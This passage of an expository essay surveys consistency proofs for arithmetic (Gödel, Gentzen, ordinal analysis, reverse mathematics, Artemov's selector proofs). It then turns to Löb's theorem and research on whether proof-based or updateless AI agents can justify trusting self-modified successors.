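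PA is strong enough to carry out the first half of this argument, so it proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do. This is the second theorem, which Gödel and von Neumann each noticed within months. Löb's theorem, the subject of the next section, generalises it. Finitary reasoning seems to fit inside PA, so there is apparently no finitary proof that PA is consistent, let alone that set theory is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018), Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays accepted in April 1931 that nobody could formalise Ackermann's proof in arithmetic, but could not see where it would fail.

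By 1933, Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen had independently shown that PA is consistent if intuitionistic arithmetic is. Intuitionistic arithmetic has the same axioms as PA but a stricter logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. The proof rewrites "A or B" as "not both not-A and not-B", and "some x has A" as "not every x lacks A". Whenever PA proves a statement, intuitionistic arithmetic proves the rewritten version. The rewriting leaves 0 = 1 unchanged, so if PA proved 0 = 1, intuitionistic arithmetic would too. This was enough to establish PA's consistency for anyone who already trusted intuitionistic arithmetic. By Hilbert's standard it only moved the problem, as Gentzen recognised in a letter of 1933, because the second theorem also rules out a finitary consistency proof for intuitionistic arithmetic.

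### Gentzen's proof and the ordinal ε₀

In 1936, Gentzen published a different kind of proof, which uses a form of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers. Ordinary induction works because a decreasing sequence of whole numbers must stop. A decreasing sequence of pairs of whole numbers must also stop if one compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. A sequence can drop from (2, 1) to (1, 1000000), but after at most a million more steps the first number must fall again, and it can fall only finitely often.

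Ordinals measure the lengths of such orderings. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers. The pair (a, b) corresponds to ω·a + b, so the pairs fill the ordinals below ω². Triples fill those below ω³, and continuing in this way leads to ω^ω, then ω^(ω^ω), and so on. The first ordinal beyond all these towers is ε₀ (epsilon-zero). Any ordinal below ε₀ is a finite sum of powers of ω, with exponents that are smaller sums of the same kind. These sums are finite expressions, and a computer can tell which of two is larger. Induction up to ε₀ is the principle that if a property holds for an ordinal below ε₀ whenever it holds for all smaller ordinals, then it holds for every ordinal below ε₀. The principle works because no decreasing sequence of these ordinals goes on for ever.

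Gentzen connected ordinals to proofs through the idea of a cut, a step that establishes an intermediate result, uses it and then drops it. In pure logic one can remove all cuts from a proof. Every formula that remains is then part of the conclusion, so no proof can end in a contradiction. In PA the induction axioms block this procedure. Kurt Schütte's 1950 version shows most clearly how ordinals help. He replaced induction with a rule that infers "every x has F" from the infinitely many premises F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. A PA proof then becomes an infinite tree of height ω + m for some whole number m. Removing the most complex cuts raises the height from α to at most ω^α. If the cuts have k levels of complexity, k rounds of removal raise the height to at most a tower of about k omegas, which is always below ε₀. But k can be any whole number, so no smaller ordinal bounds the height for every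 proof.

The 1938 version of Gentzen's consistency proof doesn't use infinite trees. It assigns an ordinal ord(P) below ε₀ to each supposed PA proof P of a contradiction. A mechanical procedure R turns P into another proof of a contradiction, with ord(R(P)) < ord(P). If such a proof existed, repeating R would produce an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so PA is consistent.

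PA can carry out almost all of Gentzen's argument. A small part of PA is enough to verify that R works and that the ordinals decrease. PA also proves the induction principle for each particular tower of omegas, though taller towers require induction on more complicated formulas. But it cannot prove the principle for all the towers at once. If it could, it would complete the argument and prove its own consistency.

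### Whether Gentzen assumed more than he proved

Anyone who doubts induction over the whole numbers has at least as much reason to doubt induction up to ε₀. As Zach puts the objection, the proof removes infinite notions from formal derivations, but they may return in the argument that this process always ends. William Tait argued that finitary reasoning stops at ω^ω, while Gaisi Takeuti tried to justify induction up to ε₀ on finitary grounds. No theorem can settle how far finitary reasoning extends, because Hilbert never defined "finitary" exactly.

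However, Gentzen did not simply assume a stronger theory, because he needed induction up to ε₀ only for properties that a computer can check. PA allows induction on any property its language can express, including those that involve searching through all numbers. Gentzen replaced short inductions on complicated properties with one long induction on simple ones. Takeuti noted that an even weaker assumption is enough, namely that no computable sequence of ordinals below ε₀ decreases for ever.

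Gentzen also showed how much more than PA is required. His consistency proof uses induction up to the ordinal ε₀, and in 1943 he proved directly that PA establishes induction up to every smaller ordinal. No smaller ordinal can therefore be enough for a consistency proof of this kind, since PA would then prove its own consistency.

The measurement is meaningful only if one describes the ordinals in a natural way, as a 1939 result by Alan Turing illustrates. Turing started with a theory, added the statement that it was consistent, added the statement that the enlarged theory was consistent, and continued through the ordinals. He showed that every true statement of the form "all numbers have this checkable property" is provable by stage ω + 1. But the proof hides the truth of the statement in the description of the stage, so one would have to know the statement already to know that the description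 is legitimate. The added consistency axioms therefore don't help one learn whether the statement is true. The difficulty is as great as before and harder to see, whereas Gentzen's assumption is explicit and doesn't change with the statement to be proved.

### A scale for the strength of theories

Logicians went on to find the corresponding ordinals for many other theories, in a field called ordinal analysis. In *The art of ordinal analysis*, Rathjen describes these ordinals as measures of both consistency strength and computational power. Computational power here concerns which programs a theory can prove will always finish. The functions that PA can prove computable in this sense grow no faster than those in a certain hierarchy indexed by the ordinals below ε₀.

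One theorem just beyond PA's reach concerns sequences of whole numbers. One such sequence starts with 4, written as 2². Replacing each 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 26, or 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. Replacing each 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41, and the process continues with 5, 6 and so on. The next numbers are 60 and 83, and the sequence keeps growing for an immensely long time. But writing ω in place of the base at each step gives ω^ω, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, and these ordinals always decrease, so the sequence must reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that this happens from every starting number. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove this general statement, although it can prove the result for each starting number separately.

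Theories that also talk about sets of whole numbers extend the scale. Five of them have become standard:

| Theory | Sets it guarantees | Ordinal | A theorem it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | Those whose members a computer can decide | ω^ω | A continuous function that changes sign has a zero |
| WKL₀ | Also an infinite path through every infinite binary tree | ω^ω | The Heine–Borel covering theorem |
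| ACA₀ | All those definable in the language of arithmetic | ε₀ | Every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit |
| ATR₀ | Also those obtained by repeating such definitions along any well-ordering | Γ₀ | Ulm's theorem about countable groups |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Also those whose definition uses one quantifier over all sets | Far beyond Γ₀ | The Cantor–Bendixson theorem about closed sets |

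For decades, no one could analyze full second-order arithmetic, which allows any definition in this language. *Proofs that Modify Proofs* (2024) gives a first analysis, which proves that suitable ordinal bounds exist but does not calculate them. Toshiyasu Arai has announced another analysis.

### How much of Hilbert's aim survives

The table comes from reverse mathematics, a programme that Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson started. Mathematicians normally derive theorems from axioms, but in reverse mathematics they also derive the axiom from the theorem, using the weak base theory RCA₀. This shows that no weaker axiom would have been enough to prove the theorem over RCA₀. Most classical theorems are either provable in RCA₀ or equivalent to one of the other four theories, according to *Approximation of hyperarithmetic analysis by ω-model reflection* (2024).

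By the Heine–Borel theorem, for example, if a list of open intervals covers every point from 0 to 1, then finitely many of them already do. Over RCA₀, the theorem is equivalent to the tree axiom of WKL₀.

To derive the theorem from the axiom, suppose that no finite part of the list is enough. Cut the line from 0 to 1 into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and at stage n keep the pieces that the first n intervals do not cover. Some piece always remains, so the pieces form an infinite binary tree. By the axiom, the tree has an infinite path, whose pieces shrink to a single point. Some interval on the list contains that point and therefore all sufficiently small pieces around it, which contradicts their having been kept. To derive the axiom from the theorem, take a tree with no infinite path. One can turn its dead ends into intervals that, together with the gaps between branches, cover the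 line. By Heine–Borel, finitely many of these are enough, so the tree is finite.

The tree axiom is not finitary, because a computer can generate infinite trees that have no computable infinite path. Yet Friedman proved that if a statement of the form "for every x there is a y with this checkable relation to it" is provable in WKL₀, it is also provable in primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). PRA is a theory without quantifiers that many logicians take as the formal version of finitary reasoning. The infinite methods of WKL₀ are therefore a safe shortcut to proving such statements, which is what Hilbert wanted.

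Simpson (1988), in *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program*, judged that this covers "quite a large part" of infinitary mathematics. That part includes much of analysis and algebra, but not everything Hilbert would have wished to save. For example, the theorem that bounded increasing sequences have limits needs ACA₀. *A Reverse Mathematical Analysis of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz and Basis Theorem* (2024) also notes that no theory on this scale with ordinal ω^ω proves Hilbert's own basis theorem, an 1890 result about polynomials.

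Solomon Feferman pursued a more flexible version, in which one chooses a foundation and asks what mathematics it can justify. One such foundation, predicativism, accepts the whole numbers as a completed collection but requires every other set to have a definition that doesn't refer to a totality containing the set itself. Feferman and Schütte independently found that the ordinal Γ₀ marks its limit. Feferman's approach covers more mathematics than Simpson's. Sieg (1998) reports in *Proof theory* that the bulk of classical analysis needs nothing stronger than arithmetic. But Feferman's approach requires the sceptic to trust more than finitary reasoning at the outset.

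### Theories too weak for Gödel's argument

Dan Willard still sought a theory that proves its own consistency, but he used weaker theories. His *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) brings together work that began in 1993. He added an axiom, built with Gödel's technique, stating that no proof from the theory's axioms, including this axiom itself, ends in a contradiction. By the second theorem, adding such an axiom to PA would make PA inconsistent, but Willard proved that some weaker theories remain consistent when it is added.

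These theories don't guarantee that any two numbers have a product. They can still express "x times y is z" as a relation between three numbers, and many of them prove every theorem of PA that attributes a checkable property to all numbers. Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Doubling a number n times adds n binary digits, while squaring it n times multiplies the number of digits by 2^n. Roughly, Gödel's argument needs the theory to guarantee that very long proofs have codes, and addition alone doesn't guarantee numbers that large.

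Asking for slightly more brings the impossibility back. Theories that guarantee every two numbers have a sum can prove their own consistency only for semantic tableaux, a restricted method of proof that doesn't allow cuts. Willard's *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) records that no natural theory that guarantees even that every number has a successor can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs, and that most theories with multiplication can't do so even for tableaux.

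When a theory has an axiom asserting its own consistency, a one-line proof from that axiom is no reason to believe the theory is consistent. The evidence comes from Willard's proof, which uses ordinary mathematics from outside the theory. These theories are valuable because they show which parts of arithmetic Gödel's theorem depends on, and this is similar to the value of Lynch's counterexample algorithms.

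### Consistency as a list of statements

Sergei Artemov leaves PA unchanged but states its consistency differently. Gödel's theorem concerns the single sentence "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov replaces it with a scheme, an infinite list of sentences saying that 0 does not code such a proof, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. PA proves each of them by calculation. For PA to count as proving the whole list, there must also be what Artemov calls a selector proof, which consists of a computable function s and a proof in PA that, for every x, s(x) codes a proof of the sentence about x.

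In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) constructs a selector proof of PA's consistency. For any derivation D in PA, there is a bound n on the complexity of its formulas. By Tarski's theorem, PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences of complexity up to n. With this definition, PA proves that every line of D is true and that 0 = 1 is not, so 0 = 1 isn't a line of D. The selector s performs this construction for any D, and PA proves that it always succeeds.

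In the later paper *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that this refutes the usual reading of Gödel's theorem, and compares that reading to von Neumann's mistaken proof against hidden variables. PA has unintended models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of them an extra number satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1, though it corresponds to no real proof. The single sentence rules out such numbers too, so Artemov considers it stronger than consistency. The list concerns only real proofs, and Artemov argues that this is what Hilbert meant.

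The mathematics is correct, but it may address a different question. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that a theory T has a selector proof for a checkable property exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then every number has the property". When the property is "does not code a proof of a contradiction in T", that statement becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every theory proves. Even PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent" has a selector proof of its own consistency, although it proves that it is inconsistent.

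Artemov anticipates part of this objection with a deliberately bad selector. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the check. If so, it derives the required statement from the contradiction. PA can verify that this always works, but the verification gives no reason to think that the second case never occurs. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring an informal proof of consistency that makes sense in its own right, and points out that applying Gödel's theorem requires a similar judgement. J. Barkley Rosser devised a contrived "consistency" sentence that PA proves, and logicians reject it because of what it means.

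That reply is fair, but it means that the assurance must come from the informal proof, since the existence of a selector provides none. We can tell whether any one derivation ends in 0 = 1 by reading its last line. Hilbert wanted to know this about derivations nobody has seen, and PA's verification shows only that PA has a suitable proof about each of them. Someone who doubts PA has no reason to trust those proofs. Artemov also concedes that proving set theory consistent in PA, which was closer to Hilbert's purpose, remains out of reach. Selector proofs have still been useful as a technical tool. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used them to show that certain extensions of PA are consistent if PA is.

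### The four questions applied to Hilbert's programme

Hilbert's original aim failed, and Gentzen's proof does poorly on the first of the four questions. If Tait is right about the limits of finitary reasoning, Hilbert's standard excludes the assumption that Gentzen's proof relies on. Only the restriction to WKL₀ meets that standard, by leaving out part of mathematics. Adding induction up to ε₀ to PA gives a theory that proves PA consistent but cannot prove its own consistency, and proving the new theory consistent by Gentzen's method requires a larger ordinal. No choice of ordinal avoids this problem, because Gödel's argument applies to each new theory.

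On the other two questions, Gentzen's proof is among the most successful workarounds. It has a matching limit, which Gentzen found within seven years, and it led to a scale on which logicians can compare theories that have little else in common. The wider programme also produced Gentzen's systems of natural deduction and sequent calculus, which computer scientists use to study programming languages and automated proof. It also led to proof mining, which extracts numerical bounds from proofs that seem to contain none. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) points out that proof mining mostly relies on kinds of consistency proof other than Gentzen's, including one that Gödel published in 1958.

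## Löb's theorem and agents that must trust their successors

Gödel's second theorem is about a single statement, the consistency of a theory. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a similar limit for every statement a theory can express, which restricts what the theory can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Since 2013 a few researchers have studied how this limit affects an AI system that acts only on proofs and must decide whether to replace itself with a new version.

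### The theorem and its proof

Let T be a theory such as PA, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Anyone who believes that T is sound accepts □φ → φ for every statement φ, which is the reflection principle for T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove □φ → φ only for those φ that it already proves, however harmless the other cases may seem.

Löb's theorem answered a question from Leon Henkin. Gödel's sentence G is true exactly when T does not prove it. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is true exactly when T does prove it. H could be true and provable, or false and unprovable, without obvious contradiction. But T proves that H and □H are equivalent, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H.

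The proof uses three facts about □:

- If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because it can check the proof by calculation.
- T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ), because a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ together make a proof of χ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ, because checking a proof is simple enough for T to reason about in general.

Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Gödel's technique for constructing self-referring sentences provides a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. The rest takes five steps:

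1. T proves L → (□L → φ), so it also proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
2. T proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □φ.
3. Since T proves □φ → φ, it proves □L → φ.
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore □L.
5. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

If φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to the consistency of T, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

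Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the problem in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action only if it has a proof that the action achieves its goal. Suppose the action is to switch on a successor that works the same way but is faster or cleverer. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, since a successor whose every move it could foresee would add little. It has to argue from the successor's design that the successor will act only on proofs, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore achieve the goal. The second claim is a reflection principle.

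*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) sets this argument out in full. Its agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a "suggester", a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester may propose another action if it supplies a proof, in a theory T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, and takes the fallback if the proof is faulty or missing. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback.

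Now the suggester proposes a rewrite. The new version will have its own fallback and suggester, and will accept proofs in a theory T′. To justify the rewrite, the suggester needs a proof in T with these steps:

1. The expected utility of the rewrite is the average, over everything the new version might observe, of the expected utility of what it then does.
2. If the new version always took its own fallback, the result would be at least as good as the old fallback.
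3. By inspection of its code, the new version always takes either its fallback or an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
4. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good, then it is.
5. Therefore the rewrite is at least as good as the old fallback.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on the environment, and step 3 depends on the code. Step 4 is the reflection principle for T′. If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem applies to every statement for which T proves step 4, so T would have to prove that no possible action is worse than the new fallback. If T proved the principle for all statements, including 0 = 1, it would be inconsistent. An agent that uses a consistent theory therefore cannot justify even an exact copy of itself by this argument. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

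The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. If the machine makes no change, it keeps running with the same theory, which it can't prove consistent. If that theory were inconsistent, the machine could justify any action, including, by luck, the best one. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine therefore can't prove that any change is strictly better than carrying on as it is.

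### Payor's chocolate example

James Payor uses a much simpler version of the problem in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). A program is either asked whether it would like some chocolate, or given the code of another program and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. It should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but no chain of successors may lead to a program that refuses chocolate.

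A program X is "good" if every program takes the chocolate in every finite chain that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next. X is then good exactly when it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The natural design, which Payor calls Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts a program Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, Bot is good.

But Bot doesn't accept a copy of itself. It would do so only if T proved that Bot is good, which amounts to proving, for every program Y, that if T proves Y good then Y is good. If Y is a program that refuses chocolate, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that Y is good, which it isn't. A sound theory therefore cannot prove that Bot is good, even though Bot is good.

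### A tower of theories with a bottom

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff start with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and call it T₀. The theory T₁ adds the reflection principle for T₀, T₂ adds the principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor with T₆ is safe, because T₇ includes the reflection principle for T₆. The whole tower is consistent if ZFC plus a certain axiom about very large sets is consistent, which set theorists commonly assume.

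However, an agent that starts at T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀. A higher starting point only postpones the end. Extending the tower through the infinite ordinals wouldn't help either, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, which is the same fact that Gentzen's proof relies on. The agent would also become weaker with each rewrite, when it was supposed to improve. The tower replaces the original obstacle with a limit on the number of rewrites, but it does show that Löb's theorem rules out only trusting an equal or stronger theory on every statement.

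### An ascending sequence of theories

Agents could rewrite themselves indefinitely if the numbering went the other way, with each Tₙ trusting Tₙ₊₁. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contained such a sequence, in which each theory proves the full reflection principle for the next. Its theories are consistent but unsound, so an agent that uses them will believe some false statements. Later that year a workshop produced a sound alternative, which Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, credits to joint work with Paul Christiano. It is defined by

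Tₙ = PA + "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

If ZFC is consistent, then for any particular n, PA can prove by calculation that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But each n needs a separate calculation, and PA cannot prove that all of them will succeed, because that would require proving ZFC consistent.

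The argument that these theories are consistent starts by supposing, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Some smallest number n then codes a contradiction, which makes Tₙ's extra axiom trivially true and Tₙ equivalent to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is then PA plus the consistency of PA, Tₙ₋₂ adds one more level, and T₀ is a finite tower that ZFC can prove consistent. So ZFC proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this by calculation and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The later theories are consistent too, since a contradiction in one of them would produce a contradiction in the one before. Each theory's extra axiom is therefore true, and the theories are sound.

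Trust between these theories covers only some statements. Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(k), then φ(k)" for every φ(k) of the form

for all ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ),

where a computer can decide whether ψ(k, ℓ) holds for any given k and ℓ. If such a statement is false, there is a counterexample ℓ, and Tₙ₊₁ can verify it by calculation. A proof of the false statement would then make Tₙ₊₁ inconsistent, and Tₙ proves that it isn't. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". It has the right form if the environment is computable, since only a limited amount of computation can happen by time ℓ.

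This form is less restrictive than it looks. Fallenstein and Soares show that it includes some comparisons of total reward over an endless future. Let uₜ and vₜ be the expected rewards at time t, between 0 and 1, after the proposed action and after the fallback. Let γₜ be weights with a finite sum, which make distant rewards count for less. The proposed action is at least as good exactly when, for all M and N,

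Σ(t ≤ M) γₜuₜ + Σ(t > M) γₜ ≥ Σ(t ≤ N) γₜvₜ.

The left side uses the highest possible reward after time M, so each case needs only a finite calculation, as long as the rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights are computable fractions. As M and N grow, the two sides approach the true totals.

Logicians call this sequence descending because each theory proves everything the next one does and more. But Fallenstein observes that the ordinals measuring the theories' strength can't fall forever. From some point on they are all the same, so by that measure the successors stop losing strength.

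### The procrastination paradox

A claim that something will happen eventually doesn't have the permitted form, and there is good reason to be careful with such claims. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait. If it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. If it trusts its own future proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it may as well wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

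This is the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares formalise it with the same proof that justified rewriting, using a theory that contains its own reflection principle. An agent that uses ZFC avoids the paradox because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

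The unsound sequence fails this test. Suppose each agent in a chain uses a theory from this sequence and waits if it can prove that a later agent will press the button. Each theory proves the full reflection principle for the next, so every agent can find such a proof and wait. Then no agent presses the button, and all the proofs are wrong. Checking the theories for consistency would not reveal this failure. An agent that uses the sound sequence can't reason this way, because its trust doesn't extend to claims that something will eventually happen. Fallenstein and Soares report that almost the same paradox also arises for a system that Christiano and others designed to avoid the obstacle by replacing proofs with probabilities.

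### How much trust an endless sequence allows

Logicians had found both kinds of sequence by the 1980s. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits the sound one to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, who answered a question posed by Haim Gaifman. In 1988 Albert Visser constructed a sequence with full reflection, whose theories are also consistent but unsound.

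The logicians Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) also determined how far trust can extend, in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*. They proved that there is an endless computable sequence of theories in which each proves the next correct about all statements of the form "for every k there is an ℓ such that ψ(k, ℓ)", and all the theories are in fact correct about them. This goes one step beyond Fallenstein's form. They also proved that no such sequence exists for the next step, statements of the form "for every k there is an ℓ such that for every m, ψ(k, ℓ, m)".

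The impossibility proof uses Gödel's second theorem again. A theory is reliable here if it is correct about all statements with three alternating quantifiers, and D is the claim that there is an endless computable sequence of reliable theories, each proving the next one reliable. The proof works in basic arithmetic with D as an extra axiom. The first theory in the sequence, T₀, proves that T₁ is reliable. Every theory from T₁ onwards also proves the next one reliable. This is a true statement of the form "for every place in the sequence there is a proof", and a reliable theory never contradicts a true statement of that form. So T₀ is consistent with the claim that a suitable sequence starts at T₁, and therefore with D. Basic arithmetic with D thus proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and D is false.

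This is a matching limit for the ascending sequence. It applies to any agent that has to write its successor's code, because the agent must compute which theory comes next. Łełyk and Walsh ask whether sequences that no computer can list might avoid the limit, and find that the answer depends on how one describes the sequence in arithmetic.

The most trusting permitted sequence covers claims like "someone will press the button." The paradox doesn't return, because the theories prove only true claims of that kind. If an agent in such a chain waits because it has a proof that a later one will press the button, then a later one will. At least one agent must therefore fail to find a proof and press the button itself. Soundness ensures that the button gets pressed, but doesn't guarantee that any agent can find the proof that would justify a harmless delay.

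The study of trust between theories is also connected to Gentzen's ordinals. The theories that mathematicians use seem to line up by strength, with no endless descents, and Pakhomov and Walsh note that the known exceptions are artificial. They proved that when the trust is about statements of the form "for every set of whole numbers, ...", there are no endless descents, computable or not, even among artificial theories, as long as the theories extend ACA₀ and are correct about such statements. Each of these theories therefore has a rank in the order of trust. For theories somewhat stronger than ACA₀, the rank equals the ordinal that measures the theory's strength.

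### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor repairs the chocolate program by changing what it has to prove. Call a program certified if it takes the chocolate and T proves, for every successor it accepts, that the successor is certified. In symbols, with X and Y standing for programs:

certified(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y, if X accepts Y then □certified(Y).

The new Bot accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is certified. The new Bot takes the chocolate, so to show that it is itself certified, we only need to prove that, for every Y, if T proves Y certified, then T proves Y certified. This is trivially true, so the new Bot accepts its own copy.

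The definition of "certified" refers to itself, but only inside □, which Gödel's technique allows. A reader of Payor's post worried that many different properties might fit the definition, so that programs using different ones would reject one another. The reader then withdrew the objection because T proves, by Löb's theorem, that all such properties are equivalent.

If T is sound, every certified program is good. The first program in a chain takes the chocolate, and T proves that any successor the program accepts is certified. Since T is sound, the successor is certified, so it takes the chocolate too, and the same reasoning applies to each later successor. The program's builders still have to believe that T is sound, but the program never has to prove it.

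Payor asks whether this is a real solution or closer to a hack, in which self-reference merely lets a program approve its own design. There is some evidence that it is more than a hack. Whenever T proves a program good, T also proves it certified, so the new Bot accepts every successor that the old Bot accepted. The new Bot also accepts the old Bot, which was built differently.

But the new Bot wrongly rejects a program that accepts Y whenever T proves that T proves Y certified. This program is safe if T is sound. To certify it, T would have to prove □□certified(Y) → □certified(Y) for every Y, including one that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove □certified(Y) for that Y, which is false if T is sound. The repair works because the extra □ in the definition happens to match the proof search Bot already performs. As Payor concedes, it doesn't give Bot any trust in its own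 theory.

Payor's tentative explanation is that the old Bot looked for one fixed-length proof that all future proofs, of any length, would be reliable, whereas the new Bot has to establish only that each successor will come with its own proof. Payor adds that a commenter called Giles had proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

The repair also depends on the goal, because every program in the chain has to take the chocolate for itself. Suppose instead that only one program in the chain has to press a button, and call a program certified if it presses the button or hands over to a program that T proves certified. A program that never presses the button and always hands over to an exact copy of itself is then certified exactly when T proves that it is certified. The statement that it is certified is therefore a Henkin sentence, so T proves it, and the program is certified although no program in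 the chain ever presses the button. The procrastination paradox returns even when T is sound, because certification no longer implies that the goal will be met.

### Replacing proofs with expected utility

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves several results of this kind, presented as mathematical sketches. An agent trusts itself at another moment if it does not want to change what it will do then. An agent's properties tile if this trust holds over time. Demski and colleagues hope eventually to apply the same idea to people deciding whether to trust an AI system.

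Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent using UDT takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Committing to pay earns ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. An agent that follows either of the two most popular decision theories keeps its money once it has seen heads. Before the toss, it would therefore want to change its own future behaviour, so those theories don't tile.

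UDT has two versions. UDT 1.1 compares complete policies, each listing a response to every possible observation, and picks the one with the highest expected utility according to the agent's beliefs before any observation. UDT 1.0 uses the same initial beliefs but chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must choose twice between a red and a green button. It knows which attempt it is on, but its memory of the first choice is erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects to press red on the other attempt will press red.

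Demski and colleagues show that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming only Policy Fairness, which says that the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For each policy in which the agent modifies itself, there is another in which it only pretends to do so and then behaves exactly as the modified version would. The outward behaviour is the same, so the two policies are equally good. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in one enormous calculation and so never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee.

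UDT 1.0 is closer to the real problem. The first theorem about it adds an assumption called Policy Coordination, which says that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of its responses, judged separately, is at least as good as the agent's actual response. The theorem follows almost at once. Demski and colleagues complain that this assumption "plays too large a role", because the agent trusts itself only because it believes, without justification, that its own decisions are good. The assumption is nearly the desired conclusion, so most of the difficulty now lies in justifying it.

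Their main theorem about UDT 1.0 divides the work among five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so, given that it will make the forced response anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: for any two decisions, consider the pair of responses that would be best together. If the agent knows only that its second response will be the one from that pair, it must expect at least as much utility as if it knew exactly what that response was.
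- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the best second response, judged separately, is also the best one in combination with a suitable first response that involves no self-modification.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions will result.

The proof compares a self-modification with the best ordinary action. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth the same as a pretence combined with the forced response, and this combination is worth no more than the best pair of responses. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well if it knows only that its second response will come from the best pair. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure then imply that this second response is the one it expects to choose anyway. The self-modification is therefore worth no more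 than the best ordinary action.

This improves on the coordination assumption, because the agent now reasons about a decision procedure whose outputs it doesn't know. But Faith in Joint Argmax is still a very strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The conclusion also concerns only the agent's own expectations, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could satisfy all five assumptions, keep its design unchanged and still act disastrously.

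### Allowing the agent to misjudge its choices

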